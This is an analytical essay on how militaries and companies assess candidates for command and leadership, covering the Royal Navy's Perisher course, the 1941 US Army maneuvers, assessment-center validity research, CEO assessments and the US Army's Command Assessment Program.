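Published failure rates differ. In 2012 four officers started the course and three passed, and in 2021 five went to sea and three passed, for a combined failure rate of one third. The Royal Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders tested to limit by HMS Sutherland and 814 NAS* (2020) gives the share who pass as "typically fewer than half", without specifying the years. Forces News describes a failure rate above 50 percent over the course's history as a rumor.

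These figures could all be accurate. The 2021 count leaves out anyone who failed ashore, and if only 45 percent passed in the long run, six or more out of nine would still pass about one time in six. The count of nine is the firmest evidence for recent years, but nine is too few to establish a rate. The Navy's needs also matter, because a failure rate much above a quarter would leave it short of executive officers, all of whom must have passed. The captain in charge of sea training told Hennessy that the service wanted eight officers to take the course each year and, if possible, six of them to pass.

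### What one examiner can see

Perisher avoids several of the problems that make military exercises hard to score. All the candidates on a course command the same submarine and crew, so a strong crew cannot explain why one did better than another. They also face many of the same hunters. Teacher sees each candidate make many decisions, so the assessment depends less on any single run, which can mislead.

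On the 2012 course, Lieutenant Commander Sam Owen spent three and a half hours trying to photograph a harbor light at the end of a narrowing underwater canyon, until the permanent captain refused to go on. Owen said afterward that he should have turned back ten minutes earlier, when his instinct told him the run would fail, even though he had calculated that it could work. Another candidate hesitated so long that a senior officer had a plate of raw steak brought to him and told him to "Decide!" Both men passed. A third steered past the frigates and placed simulated sensors at the mouth of a sea loch, which Hennessy thought he did well, but he left the boat on the next-to-last day of the course. A visitor who judged the candidates on that weekend alone would probably have ranked them differently from Teacher, who had watched them for months.

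Teacher also does not have to judge candidates by results. Commander Ryan Ramsey, who was Teacher in 2013, told Hennessy that Teacher fails a candidate he considers unsafe, and that captains learn to take "risky decisions, not dangerous ones." Forces News lists typical reasons for failure, such as regularly losing track of the situation or relying too heavily on one instrument. A candidate can make a mistake and still pass if he notices and corrects it before it endangers the submarine.

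Because the opponent is live, the course tests more than seamanship. According to the Royal Navy, a frigate can hunt by listening in silence or by sending out pulses of sound, which are more effective but give away its position. A helicopter pilot who sailed on Tireless said he would start by working out what the submarine was there to do. If it had come to photograph a lighthouse, he would hover there and wait. The candidate has to expect this and decide whether the photograph is worth the risk. One of the senior officers aboard said this depends on whether the whole war rests on the mission or the picture would just be nice to have. Weighing the mission's importance to the war is strategic, but someone else has chosen the mission, so the course mostly tests tactical judgment.

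The hunters' skill varies from year to year. In 2013 they included the captain of HMS Portland, whose tactics even Triumph's experienced officers found hard to read. In the 2022 exercises the submarine faced trainee helicopter crews who had never worked with a real submarine. The Navy also revised parts of the course between 2012 and 2013 to reflect recent operations. Because Teacher controls the smoke, he can make one candidate's run harder than another's. Owen wondered whether Teacher had done this to him, and Ramsey told Hennessy that he had not. Comparing candidates is therefore reasonable within a course but much less so across years.

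Having a single judge keeps the standard consistent within a course, but nothing cancels out his mistakes. The 2012 Teacher had once commanded one of the four candidates and must have had an opinion of him before the course began. All Teachers have passed the course, and Ben Haskins, who passed under Ramsey in 2013, was Teacher by 2021. This passes on a shared standard, along with any shared prejudice about what makes a good captain. A second opinion would be easy to get. An admiral and another captain watched the final day in 2013, and if each had written down a verdict before talking to Ramsey, the Navy would have learned how often experienced judges agree.

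### The officers who never command

Perisher has severe range restriction, because officers who fail never command a submarine and nobody learns how many would have done well.

Suppose 80 officers take the course over ten years, 60 pass, and 57 of those become good captains. The table uses invented numbers to show two possibilities for the 20 who fail.

| | Good captains among the 60 who passed | Officers among the 20 who failed who would have been good captains | Share of good captains if all 80 had commanded |
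|---|---|---|---|
| The course detects ability | 57 | 5 | 78% |
| The course detects almost nothing | 57 | 18 | 94% |

In both cases, the Navy sees that 95 percent of its captains are good. In the first case much of that is due to the course, but in the second the course has ended 18 promising careers to raise the share of good captains by about one percentage point.

The course's reputation does not help decide between the two. Lang repeats a story, which he says is probably apocryphal, about a Russian admiral who said that the best submarine would have American technology, Russian weapons and a British captain. Former American submariners told Hennessy that British captains were bolder than their own, but they attributed this partly to the US Navy having become more averse to risk. Captains of equal ability would behave differently under the two navies' policies.

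The direct way to find out whether officers who failed would have made good captains is to give some of them submarines, but the Navy has good reason not to. A submarine carries 120 to 160 people and costs one to two billion pounds to replace. If an unsuitable captain raises the chance of losing the boat by one percentage point, the expected loss from each such appointment is 10 to 20 million pounds and between one and two lives. The Navy can therefore sensibly turn away several good officers to avoid one bad one. It would still be useful to know how many good officers it turns away, especially when it needs six officers to pass each year.

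The Navy could gather evidence with less danger by having Teacher rank the officers who pass, then comparing the ranking with their later performance as executive officers and captains. If those who barely passed did as well as those at the top, the pass mark would probably be too strict, or the course would not be measuring what captains need. The Navy could also let a few officers who narrowly failed serve as executive officers under a captain who could overrule them, though this would require an exception to the rule that executive officers must have passed. A similar trial would be much less risky in the US Army's opposing force, where leaders also have to qualify before they fight, because a bad decision in the California desert loses only simulated tanks.

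### The maneuvers of 1941

In 1941 the US Army's generals already had commands, and General George Marshall, the chief of staff, needed to know which of them to replace before the country entered the war. By the middle of the year the Army had grown to 1.4 million men, many of them draftees or part-time National Guard soldiers. That autumn Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who ran the Army's training, staged the first American maneuvers in which whole armies fought each other, in Louisiana in September and in the Carolinas in November. According to a catalogue description of Gabel's *The U.S. Army GHQ maneuvers of 1941*, Marshall saw the maneuvers as a "combat college for troop leading" for rising officers.

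The battles were deliberately unequal. The lawyer and writer Thaddeus Holt (1992) describes the first Louisiana battle in an article that HistoryNet republished. Lieutenant General Walter Krueger's 270,000 men faced Lieutenant General Ben Lear's 130,000, to test whether Lear's two armored divisions could make up for the difference in numbers. They were not enough. One of them, Major General George Patton's division, failed to break through at a crossroads, and Krueger's army pushed Lear's back.

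Patton and his division lost the first battle but won the second a week later, after changing sides and driving nearly 200 miles in 24 hours to come up behind Lear at Shreveport. The plan came from Krueger's chief of staff, Colonel Dwight Eisenhower. When Patton was cut off from his supplies, he kept moving partly by buying gasoline at civilian filling stations.

Umpires decided each clash by adding up the firepower on both sides, with one point for a rifle and six for a medium machine gun. The most disputed rules concerned tanks. An antitank gun could knock out up to one tank a minute at an unrealistically long range, and a tank could destroy the gun only by driving over it. Holt attributes these rules to the bias of McNair, who believed that mobile antitank guns could stop massed tanks. In the Carolinas, antitank guns battered the other armored division, and the chief of the Armored Force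 complained that "We were licked by a set of umpires' rules." McNair had therefore helped set the conditions under which tank commanders failed, and he also reported on those commanders to Marshall.

McNair did not judge generals mainly by who won. After Louisiana, Time (1941) reported, he blamed many of the repeated weaknesses on a lack of discipline and said that a commander who could not develop it "must be replaced." *Training in the Ground Army 1942-1945*, an Army history (Wiley 1948), records that he also scolded senior commanders for being reluctant to remove incompetent subordinates. These were sensible things to look for, because a general can win a mock battle when the umpires favor him or the enemy gets stuck in a swamp, but troops who stare at enemy planes instead of taking cover have usually been badly trained for months.

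Some decisions also revealed a commander's judgment regardless of the result. In the last Carolina battle, scouts working for Lieutenant General Hugh Drum captured a complete set of the enemy's plans. Drum had victory within reach, but he diverted troops against an armored raid whose commander had no intention of pressing on. Because luck had favored him, his failure to win is better evidence about his judgment than most defeats would be.

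### What decided a general's fate

Holt thinks the maneuvers "probably did not tell Marshall much" that he did not already know about regular Army officers, because Marshall had spent his career filling a little black book with notes on officers he had observed. Eisenhower did well in Louisiana, but his superiors already considered him one of the best officers in the Army, so the exercise deserves little credit for identifying him.

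The ratings from the maneuvers also had a mixed record. After Louisiana, McNair rated Patton "Good; division possibly his ceiling," but Patton went on to command an army in Europe. Krueger was quick and flexible in Louisiana but became known as a slow wartime commander. Two cases are weak evidence, and Eisenhower may have been responsible for some of Krueger's speed in Louisiana, but neither case suggests that a few days of mock battle predicted how a general would fight.

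The maneuvers probably counted for more with National Guard generals, whom Marshall had seen less of. Holt writes that very few senior Guard officers passed the test. Ralph Truman, a cousin of Senator Harry Truman, and Edward Martin, a future governor of Pennsylvania, were among those who lost their divisions. Marshall removed them despite their connections, which suggests that he had strong reasons, but those reasons may not have come from the maneuvers.

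*Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*, a chapter of the Army's official history, describes one such case, in which the commander of a Guard division lost his post on 1 November 1941, about five weeks after the Louisiana maneuvers ended. Marshall wanted to replace him with one of the division's two Guard brigadiers, but the corps and army commanders thought neither was fully qualified, and the job went to a regular officer. The division belonged to Lear's army, so they had probably just seen it in the field. In another case that autumn, a brigadier general lost his command because he was often away on political business and had neglected training, faults that his superiors could have seen without any maneuver.

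Age and health also led to removals during this period. Marshall told Congress in 1940 that leadership in the field depended on "one's legs and stomach and nervous system," and that more field officers had lost their commands in the First World War for physical reasons than for any other. In July 1941 Congress gave him a faster way to remove regular officers. The board that reviewed them had instructions to ignore past achievements and consider only "today's performance." From June to November the Army removed 195, more than five times as many as in the previous five years. They included 117 lieutenant colonels and 31 colonels but no generals, so the total doesn't measure how many division commanders lost their jobs because of the maneuvers. The maneuvers did add pressure to remove officers. Soon after those in Louisiana, Marshall sent 26 letters to senior commanders and heads of schools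 complaining of a "shocking lack of attention" to removal cases.

The evidence therefore suggests that the maneuvers played a modest role. They exposed poor training and gave Marshall an occasion to act, but age, health and reputation had already narrowed the choice, and he trusted his own earlier impressions of the regular officers. Rawson (2011), in a thesis on the American divisions that went to Normandy, argues that the Army chose their commanders successfully 75 percent of the time by combining written efficiency ratings with personal networks. Like the record of Perisher's graduates, that figure leaves out officers who were not chosen but might have done as well.

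James Van Fleet was still a colonel on D-Day in June 1944 because Marshall had confused him with a blacklisted officer with a similar name. Once the way was open, he rose quickly, commanding a corps by the end of the war and later leading the American forces in Korea as a four-star general. His rise shows that a bad mark could hold back an able officer for years, but not that Marshall had misjudged the other man, who never got the same chance to prove him wrong.

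## Assessment centers for managers and executives

Marshall kept his judgments of officers in a notebook and in his head, and a mix-up over names held Van Fleet back for years. An assessment center, by contrast, is a procedure in which several trained assessors watch candidates work through the same simulated tasks. The assessors use what they see to rate each candidate on qualities such as planning or influence, which psychologists call dimensions.

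### From officer selection to the telephone company

Armies developed the assessment center method. Between the world wars, German army psychologists began watching officer candidates do practical tasks as well as giving them written tests. In 1942 the British army set up War Office Selection Boards, whose assessors gave groups of candidates a task, such as getting a heavy log over a wall, without appointing a leader, and noted who took charge. Kahneman's field tests in the Israeli army followed the British model and predicted almost nothing about cadets' later results.

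The US Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, tried similar tests on recruits for secret work. In one, a candidate had to build a wooden frame with two helpers who were really staff members told to dawdle, argue and insult him. The helpers could adjust to whatever he tried, so he faced a live opponent, which few assessment tasks provide. But the task tested his temper more than his strategy, because the helpers' job was to stop him from finishing.

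AT&T, the American telephone company, brought the method into business in 1956, according to *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987). *The Personnel Assessment Center* (Vogels, 1973) reports that many organizations had begun using it to identify future managers. Gaugler and colleagues estimated that more than 2,000 organizations were using it by 1987. Most assessed managers, but some assessed engineers, salespeople, school administrators or soldiers. The US Army adopted a version for future battalion commanders in 2019.

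### One candidate's day

Assessment centers differ so much that Gaugler and colleagues doubted a typical one exists. The day described here is invented, but its exercises are common.

Priya manages the northern sales region of a company that makes kitchen appliances, and she wants to run one of its divisions. At 8:30 she starts an in-basket exercise. She plays a manager whose predecessor left without notice, and she has 90 minutes to deal with 25 emails and memos. In one memo, the company promises a large retailer 10,000 ovens by March. Eleven items later, she reads that a supplier's factory has flooded. She realizes the flood could delay the ovens, writes to the retailer first, and puts off a complaint about parking. Afterward, an assessor reads her replies and asks why she dealt with the items in that order.

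At 10:30 she joins five other candidates for a leaderless group discussion. Each speaks for a department that wants part of a budget, and the requests total twice the money available. Assessors sit along the walls, and each writes down what two candidates say and do. Priya makes a good case in the first five minutes and says little after that. Tom, another candidate, gives up some of his department's second-year money in return for another department's support.

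After lunch Priya has a role play. An actor plays a plant manager whose results have slipped and who blames the sales staff. The actor's instructions include mentioning a problem at home only if she asks an open question. She takes him through the figures and never learns what is wrong.

She then has two hours for a case analysis based on forty pages about whether the company should enter the Brazilian market. She recommends waiting a year and explains clearly what would change her mind.

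The day ends with a business simulation. Each of the six candidates runs a rival company for eight simulated quarters, setting its prices, advertising and output. A computer works out who sold what, and everyone sees the results before deciding again. Tom notices that two rivals are cutting prices against each other and moves into expensive ovens, which neither of them makes. Priya sticks to her opening plan until the sixth quarter.

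Only the discussion and the simulation put Priya among people who pursue their own goals and adapt to what she does. The actor adapts a little, within his instructions. The in-basket and the case require hard thinking, but the supplier doesn't react to her emails and nobody in Brazil responds to her recommendation. A company could therefore fill a day with demanding exercises and learn little about strategic competence.

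### From notes to a score

Assessors try to keep watching and judging apart. During an exercise they write down what the candidate does. Afterward they sort the notes by dimension and give each dimension a rating, here from 1 to 5. Priya's ratings might look like this:

| | In-basket | Group discussion | Role play | Case analysis | Simulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinking | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
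| Influence | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Planning | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Average | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The assessors then meet and agree on an overall rating, by discussion or by a formula. In the programs that Gaugler and colleagues collected, assessors trained for an average of seven and a half days and spent about 1.6 hours per candidate combining their evidence. At that rate, Priya's group of six would take nearly ten hours after the exercises end.

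Suppose Tom's ratings for strategic thinking, in the same order, are 2, 4, 3, 2 and 5, which also average 3.2. If the company counts the simulation twice because it involves the most direct competition, Tom's average rises to 3.5 and Priya's stays at 3.2. Which of them looks like the better strategist therefore depends on the weights, which someone should choose before seeing the ratings. Counting the simulation twice also gives more influence to a single afternoon, when Tom may have been lucky with his rivals.

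### What became of AT&T's managers

AT&T's research on its first center became known as the Management Progress Study. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Bray & Howard (1983)*, a catalogue entry that uses the data to compare career success with happiness, covers 422 men who worked for the Bell telephone companies between 1956 and 1980. Experts rated them using the methods of an assessment center, and the researchers returned to them in several waves. By the fifth wave they had lost 37 percent. The entry gives the percentage of the remaining 266 at each management level, which works out to these numbers:

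| Management level | Men |
|---|---|
| 7 (president) | 0 |
| 6 (vice president) | 3 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 3 (normal for college graduates) | 101 |
| 2 | 87 |
| 1 (mostly men without college) | 31 |

The study followed people for more than two decades, which few selection studies do, and that is long enough for a junior manager to reach his highest level. But only 16 of the 266 got to level 5 or above, where strategy is likely to be a large part of the job. Even if the assessors had rated half of those 16 highly, statistical uncertainty would leave the true share anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. The missing 37 percent could also include some of the most successful men as well as some of the least. The study is therefore much better evidence about who becomes a middle manager than about who makes a good strategist at the top.

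Promotion is also a risky criterion if the people who decide promotions have seen the ratings. Suppose a company gives 50 of its 100 managers a high rating at random. Their bosses trust the ratings and promote 30 of the high-rated managers and 10 of the others. The correlation between rating and promotion is .41, although the ratings mean nothing. A company can avoid this by withholding the ratings from bosses until it has compared them with the managers' later careers. Gaugler and colleagues included experiments in which nobody used the ratings to make decisions. They also found no difference in validity between studies where bosses could have known the ratings and studies where they could not. This makes it less likely that leaked ratings explain the validity found for assessment centers.

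### How well the scores predict

Gaugler and colleagues combined 107 correlations from 50 studies between candidates' overall ratings and later results. The correlations ranged from −.25, where candidates with higher ratings tended to do worse, to .78. Small samples explain part of this range. A typical study had about 55 candidates, so even if the true correlation were .25 everywhere, about one study in twenty would find a correlation below 0 or above .50. After correcting for this and other distortions, they estimated an average validity of .37. Validity still seemed to differ between centers, and was between .20 and .54 for about four in five of them.

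Validity was higher in centers that used more types of exercises, employed psychologists instead of managers as assessors, or had candidates rate one another. Longer assessor training and more days of observation made no detectable difference. The second finding is useful to companies with limited budgets, though centers with long training may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

Validity also depended on the result being predicted, and was highest when the criterion was a superior's rating of the candidate's potential. One explanation is that assessors and superiors share an idea of what a promising manager looks like. A center could then predict superiors' opinions well without detecting the ability a company needs in its executives. Gaugler and colleagues could not rule this out by checking for leaked ratings, because assessors and superiors can share a prejudice without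 talking to each other.

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to .29 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. From the 1987 analysis, they kept only the studies that used job performance as the outcome. They then added two newer collections of studies, one by Hardison and Sackett and one by Hermelin and colleagues.

| Collection | Samples or studies | Observed correlation | Corrected estimate |
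|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, job performance only | 44 | .25 | .32 |
| Hardison and Sackett, 2006 | 49 | .20 | .26 |
| Hermelin and colleagues, 2007 | 27 | .17 | .26 |
| All three, weighted by sample size | | | .29 |

Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from correcting for unreliable performance ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, so even a perfect test could not correlate perfectly with one supervisor's opinion. To estimate the correlation with true performance, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. That reliability is about .60, so for the second row, .20 divided by .77 gives .26. Supervisors seem to agree even less about managers than about other workers. With a reliability of .46, the combined estimate would be about .33.

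The drop from .37 to .29 is modest in practice. If a company compares two candidates, the one with the higher score will be the better performer about 62 percent of the time at a validity of .37 and about 59 percent at .29. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, ranked highest in the new ranking at .42, which gives about 64 percent. But their validity varied more across settings than that of assessment centers. Toward the bottom of the likely range, structured interviews had a validity of .18 and assessment centers .17, so a badly run version of either predicts performance only weakly.

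### The dispute over range restriction

Sackett and colleagues lowered their estimates for many other selection methods more than for assessment centers. They mainly objected to the use of the standard correction for range restriction, which raises a correlation to make up for the missing results of rejected candidates. They accept the formula but argue that other researchers have applied it to the wrong studies.

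Some studies test applicants and wait to see how those who get the job perform. If a company hires the top half on the test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60 percent of the spread among all applicants, and a large correction makes sense. Other studies test current employees, who were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview, so their test scores are nearly as spread out as those of the original applicants. If the interview and the test correlate at .5 and the company hired the top half on the interview, the spread among employees is still about 92 percent of the spread among applicants.

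Suppose the observed correlation in the second kind of study is .25. The correct adjustment raises it to .27, but an adjustment borrowed from the first kind raises it to .40. According to Sackett and colleagues, researchers often borrowed adjustments this way. In one well-known collection of 245 interview studies, researchers took the adjustment from the 14 studies that reported the necessary figures and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had made the same mistake and taught it to their students.

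The correction for range restriction matters less for assessment centers than the dispute over it suggests. Gaugler and colleagues coded 90 percent of their studies as having no range restriction, then mistakenly used .90 as the share of the original spread of scores that remained after selection. Removing the correction lowers the estimate for job performance from .36 to .32. The rest of the drop, to .29, comes from the newer studies, which found weaker correlations even before any correction.

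Critics focused on tests of cognitive ability, whose estimated validity fell from .51 to .31. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) mainly argues that employers select for ability even when they give no test. Interviewers notice who reasons well, many jobs require a degree, and people tend to end up in work that suits their abilities. Current employees would then already have a narrow range of ability, and failing to correct for this would make the tests look worse than they are. Kulikowski also objects that Sackett and colleagues mixed simple and complex jobs, although ability predicts performance better in complex ones.

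This objection deserves more weight for senior managers than for clerks, because managers have usually passed several rounds of selection. But it probably makes little difference for assessment centers. In one of the studies that Sackett and colleagues cite, overall center ratings correlated at .45 with cognitive ability. Even if every manager in a study came from the top tenth in ability, the spread of their center ratings would shrink by only about 9 percent. It would shrink more if companies had long promoted people for speaking well in meetings, because speaking well also earns higher ratings in a center's group discussions. Defending a large correction for assessment centers would require showing that earlier promotions depended on qualities very close to those the centers rate.

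### Exercises and dimensions

An assessment center can predict performance without measuring the dimensions on its rating form. Priya's ratings show why psychologists worry about this. Her ratings for strategic thinking run from 2 to 5 across the exercises, but they should be similar if it were a stable quality that the assessors could see. Within each exercise, her three ratings are never more than a point apart. The assessors seem to have based all three on how well she did in the exercise overall.

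Researchers study this with generalizability theory, a set of methods for dividing the variation in ratings among its sources. One source is general performance, because some candidates do better than others at everything. Another is how well a candidate does in a particular exercise, across all dimensions. A third is the candidate's level on a dimension across exercises, which is what a score for "strategic thinking" is supposed to represent. The rest comes from combinations of these, differences between assessors, and chance.

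Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, says psychologists have had doubts for 70 years about dimensions, the competencies that assessment centers rate. After reviewing four large studies, Dewberry concludes "beyond reasonable doubt" that centers measure general performance and performance in particular exercises, not stable competencies. Dewberry wants organizations to stop using centers to measure competencies, partly for ethical reasons. A manager who is told she is average at strategic thinking might spend a year on a strategy course when her real difficulty is speaking up in a group.

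*What Do Assessment Center Ratings Reflect?* (Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 19 centers with 4,963 candidates and 272,528 ratings, or about 55 ratings per candidate. General performance and performance in particular exercises were again the largest sources of variation, which supports the core of Dewberry's case. But the size of every reliable source of variation, including the dimensions, differed substantially between centers. Ingold and colleagues also highlighted a combined effect, in which a candidate shows a quality in one exercise but not in others. For example, a candidate might think strategically when facing rivals but poorly when given forty pages to read.

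Given these differences between centers, some can probably measure dimensions. In 2013 Guenole and four colleagues reported on a large center where dimensions accounted for more of the variation in scores than exercises did. A company can use its own data to find out which kind of center it has. Without such data, it should assume that its dimension scores mostly reflect something other than the dimensions, since that is the usual result.

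Suppose, using invented numbers, that general performance accounts for 30 percent of the variation in single ratings, the exercise for 40 percent, the dimension for 3 percent, and effects specific to a single rating for 27 percent. Averaging a dimension's ratings over five exercises divides the exercise effect and the rating-specific effects by five, leaving 8 and 5.4, while general performance stays at 30 and the dimension at 3. General performance then accounts for about 65 percent of the variation in the averaged score, and the dimension for about 6 percent. The score labeled "strategic thinking" is therefore a fairly reliable measure of how well the candidate did overall, but a poor measure of strategic thinking.

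Comparing one person's scores on two dimensions isn't very informative, because both scores include general performance and the exercise effects, which cancel out. The remaining variation is 3 parts from the dimensions and 5.4 parts specific to single ratings, so only about 36 percent of the variation in such comparisons reflects real differences between the dimensions. If Priya scored higher in planning than in influence, the difference would be mostly noise.

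The exercise effect may still be useful, because some people are better with documents than with a room full of rivals, and a division head needs to deal with both. To find out whether Priya's 5 on the case reflects a skill or a lucky topic, the company would have to give her another case on a different subject. If she did well again, the company would have good reason to rely on her for written analysis. For strategic competence, this suggests running several competitive exercises and reporting how the candidate did in them, instead of rating "strategic thinking" in tasks that have no opponent.

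### Interviews with candidates for chief executive

Most research on assessment centers concerns managers early in their careers. Among the studies Gaugler and colleagues collected that reported candidates' ages, the average was 30. Some of the best data on people about to run companies comes from long interviews instead.

*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) uses more than 2,600 assessments from ghSMART, a consulting firm that investors and boards pay at least $20,000 to assess a candidate. An interviewer spends four hours asking for specific examples of what the candidate did at every stage of life, starting in childhood. The interviewer then writes a 20- to 40-page report and grades the candidate from D to A+ on thirty characteristics, including strategic vision, persistence and listening skills.

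The thirty grades overlapped heavily, so Kaplan and Sorensen used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying scores that reproduce as much of the variation as possible. They found four factors.

| Factor | Share of the variation in grades |
|---|---|
| General ability | 32.2% |
| Interpersonal skill versus execution | 9.9% |
| Analytical skill versus charisma | 5.2% |
| Strategic focus versus attention to managerial detail | 3.9% |

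High grades for strategic vision, brainpower, creativity and analytical skills raise an executive's score on the strategic factor, and high grades for organization, efficiency, attention to detail and holding people accountable lower it. The factor therefore measures an executive's relative strength in the two sets of skills. An executive who is excellent at both gets a middling score, as does one who is mediocre at both, but their scores for general ability differ. A board that picked the highest scorer on the strategic factor could end up with an executive who has strong vision but is poorly organized.

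Companies were more likely to hire candidates with more general ability and better interpersonal skills, but the strategic factor made no clear difference. Kaplan and Sorensen note that the factor accounts for so little of the variation that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

The strategic factor did help to predict later careers. About 10 percent of the people ghSMART assessed for jobs other than chief executive later became chief executives. Candidates who scored one standard deviation higher on the strategic factor were 16.7 percent more likely to do so, which would raise 10 percent to about 12. When Kaplan and Sorensen also controlled for their research assistants' impressions of each candidate, such as whether the candidate seemed nice or inclined to take risks, the strategic factor was the only one of the four factors that remained statistically significant.

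In this paper, Kaplan and Sorensen did not study how well the candidates performed as chief executives. In an earlier study of 316 candidates, written with Mark Klebanov, they found that those who were strong on execution tended to be more successful chief executives, but that sample was too small to reveal a strategic factor. The data therefore shows that strategically minded executives become chief executives a little more often, but it does not show whether the companies they lead benefit.

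One interviewer also gives all thirty grades, after hearing the candidate's own account of the past. A candidate who tells a good story could get high grades on everything, which would look the same as general ability. Kaplan and Sorensen's results barely changed when they adjusted for some interviewers being more generous than others, but this adjustment cannot detect an interviewer who likes one candidate and raises all of that candidate's grades.

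In *Have CEOs Changed?*, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) found the same four factors in a larger sample of 4,939 candidates at 1,394 companies, and the strategic factor again explained 3.9 percent of the variation. They call it marginal but warn that the order of the factors does not show which matters most for any particular result. From 2009 on, both the candidates for chief executive and those hired were less strategic and more focused on detail than before. Over the same period, companies listed strategy skills more often among their objectives for the job. "Strategic" may have meant something different in the assessments than "strategy" did in the objectives. A board that lists "strategy" may want someone to choose markets and acquisitions, and it could reasonably give that task to a careful, detail-minded person. Decressin and colleagues found only a modest relation between the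 objectives and the characteristics of the people hired.

### Running a simulated company

A computer simulation can show what a person does when a decision goes wrong and the next one is due, which an interview or a case study does not. It can also start everyone in the same position. A well-known example is the Tailorshop, which German psychologists developed around 1980 to study how people handle complex systems. The player runs a small shirt factory for twelve simulated months, deciding on workers, wages, machines, materials, prices and advertising. The usual score is the change in the company's value.

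The simulation is difficult because decisions in one part of the company affect other parts, often after a delay. Suppose a player saves $1,000 a month by neglecting the machines, and from the fourth month on, breakdowns cost $4,000 a month. After three months the player is $3,000 ahead, but by the end of the year the player has saved $12,000 and lost $36,000 to breakdowns. In a real factory, the manager might have moved to a better job before the machines failed. The simulation shows the full result within an hour or two, which gives the player and the assessor the quick feedback that real strategic decisions lack.

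In 2011 the psychologist Daniel Danner and colleagues reported that the trend in the company's value in the game was a reliable measure and that it predicted supervisors' ratings of employees who had played. This is encouraging, but assessment centers are judged against the same kind of ratings, which have the same weaknesses here. Researchers have also argued for decades about how far such game scores measure anything beyond general intelligence.

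The Tailorshop also has no opponent who changes tactics in response to the player. Its market follows fixed equations, so a player who works them out can do equally well every time. It tests whether someone can control a complicated system, which is only one of the things a strategist needs to do.

Adding other candidates as rivals, as in Priya's simulation, solves this but makes the scores hard to compare. Tom's profits depended on two competitors who happened to start a price war. A company could instead give every candidate the same computer-run rivals, programmed to react to the candidate's decisions. But candidates can work out how the program reacts and tell one another.

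Computer simulations are also easy to repeat. A candidate could finish eight short runs in a day, and if one run has a reliability of .3, the average of eight has a reliability of about .77 by the Spearman-Brown formula. But candidates learn as they play, so unless the market and rivals change each time, later runs will mostly measure how well they remember earlier ones.

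## The US Army's Command Assessment Program, 2019 to 2025

In the summer of 2019 the US Army began testing officers in an assessment center before deciding who would command its battalions. It extended the process to colonels and sergeants major and named the combined effort the Command Assessment Program. About 750 lieutenant colonels went through the first full run in early 2020. The Army assessed nearly 2,000 candidates at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in the autumn of 2023, according to *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date* (Vestal, 2023). It made the program permanent in January 2025 and abolished it that summer.

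Before the program, a central board chose battalion commanders by reviewing their files. Until 1975, brigade and division commanders had picked them with little oversight (McConville and McGee, 2019, *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army*). Spain (2020) reports in *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* that about 1,900 officers were eligible each year for some 450 posts, and that board members spent around 90 seconds on each file. The files contained superiors' opinions but not subordinates', so an officer who bullied his soldiers could still look excellent if he impressed his bosses. In a survey of 22,000 soldiers in 2009 and 2010, 20 percent said they were serving under a toxic leader.

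### The trial at Fort Benning

General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, and Major General J.P. McGee, who ran its talent management task force, summed up the 2019 trial as "30 percent, the number 8, and from worst to first". The candidates in the trial were alternates, officers the board had ranked below the cutoff who would command only if a post opened.

The 30 percent figure includes everyone who failed or withdrew, eight of 26 officers. Three of the eight declined to take part, so five of the 23 who did take part failed, or 22 percent. Some did not pass the fitness test or meet the height and weight limits, and others showed signs of toxic behavior or scored too low on cognitive ability.

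Candidates moved an average of eight places from the board's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 23 people differ by 7.7 places on average, so the new order resembled the old one about as much as a random order would have. The alternates' files were probably much alike, which may have given the board little basis for ranking them, so one officer's rise from last to first does not show that the board had made a bad mistake. McConville and McGee admitted that they did not know whether they had it right.

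### Four days at Fort Knox

Weeks before the candidates arrived, the Army emailed ten-minute surveys to people who had worked alongside or under them. The most important question was whether the officer should command a battalion. More than 65 percent of recipients replied, compared with fewer than 15 percent for most Army surveys. The Army says research psychologists developed a later version of the questionnaire and validated it with extensive data. Colleagues' opinions, even when accurately recorded, may not predict how an officer will command.

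In their first three days at Fort Knox, candidates took the fitness test, wrote an argumentative essay, sat cognitive and personality tests, and talked alone with a psychologist. They also worked through a field leadership course in small groups. Pilgrim's *Climbing the ladder* describes one group that had only a ladder, a pipe and some rope to get past a timed obstacle. The officers failed, quickly discussed what they could have done differently, and moved on to the next obstacle.

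Denton (2021), a major who went through the program's second run, writes in *BCAP* that a published guide told candidates which events could disqualify them, which counted toward their ranking, and which only informed the interview panel. The standards were still strict, and his grader refused to count two of his push-ups.

On the fourth day, each candidate sat behind a black curtain and answered questions for 30 minutes. Three generals and two senior colonels voted, and a sergeant major, a senior psychologist and a moderator advised or kept order. Panelists had practiced on six mock candidates, some strong and some weak, to learn a common standard. They asked what candidates had done, not what they would do. Candidates had to wait 30 seconds before answering, so that people who think aloud had no advantage over people who think silently. Voices usually revealed a candidate's sex despite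 the curtain, but the sergeants major mistook half of the minority candidates for white.

After the interview, the panel held a trial vote that only the moderator could see. If two panelists differed widely, the moderator asked both to explain their votes, the junior one first, and then everyone voted again in secret. This process catches misunderstandings, but it also makes the final votes agree more than the panelists' first impressions did, so the trial votes are a better measure of the panels' reliability.

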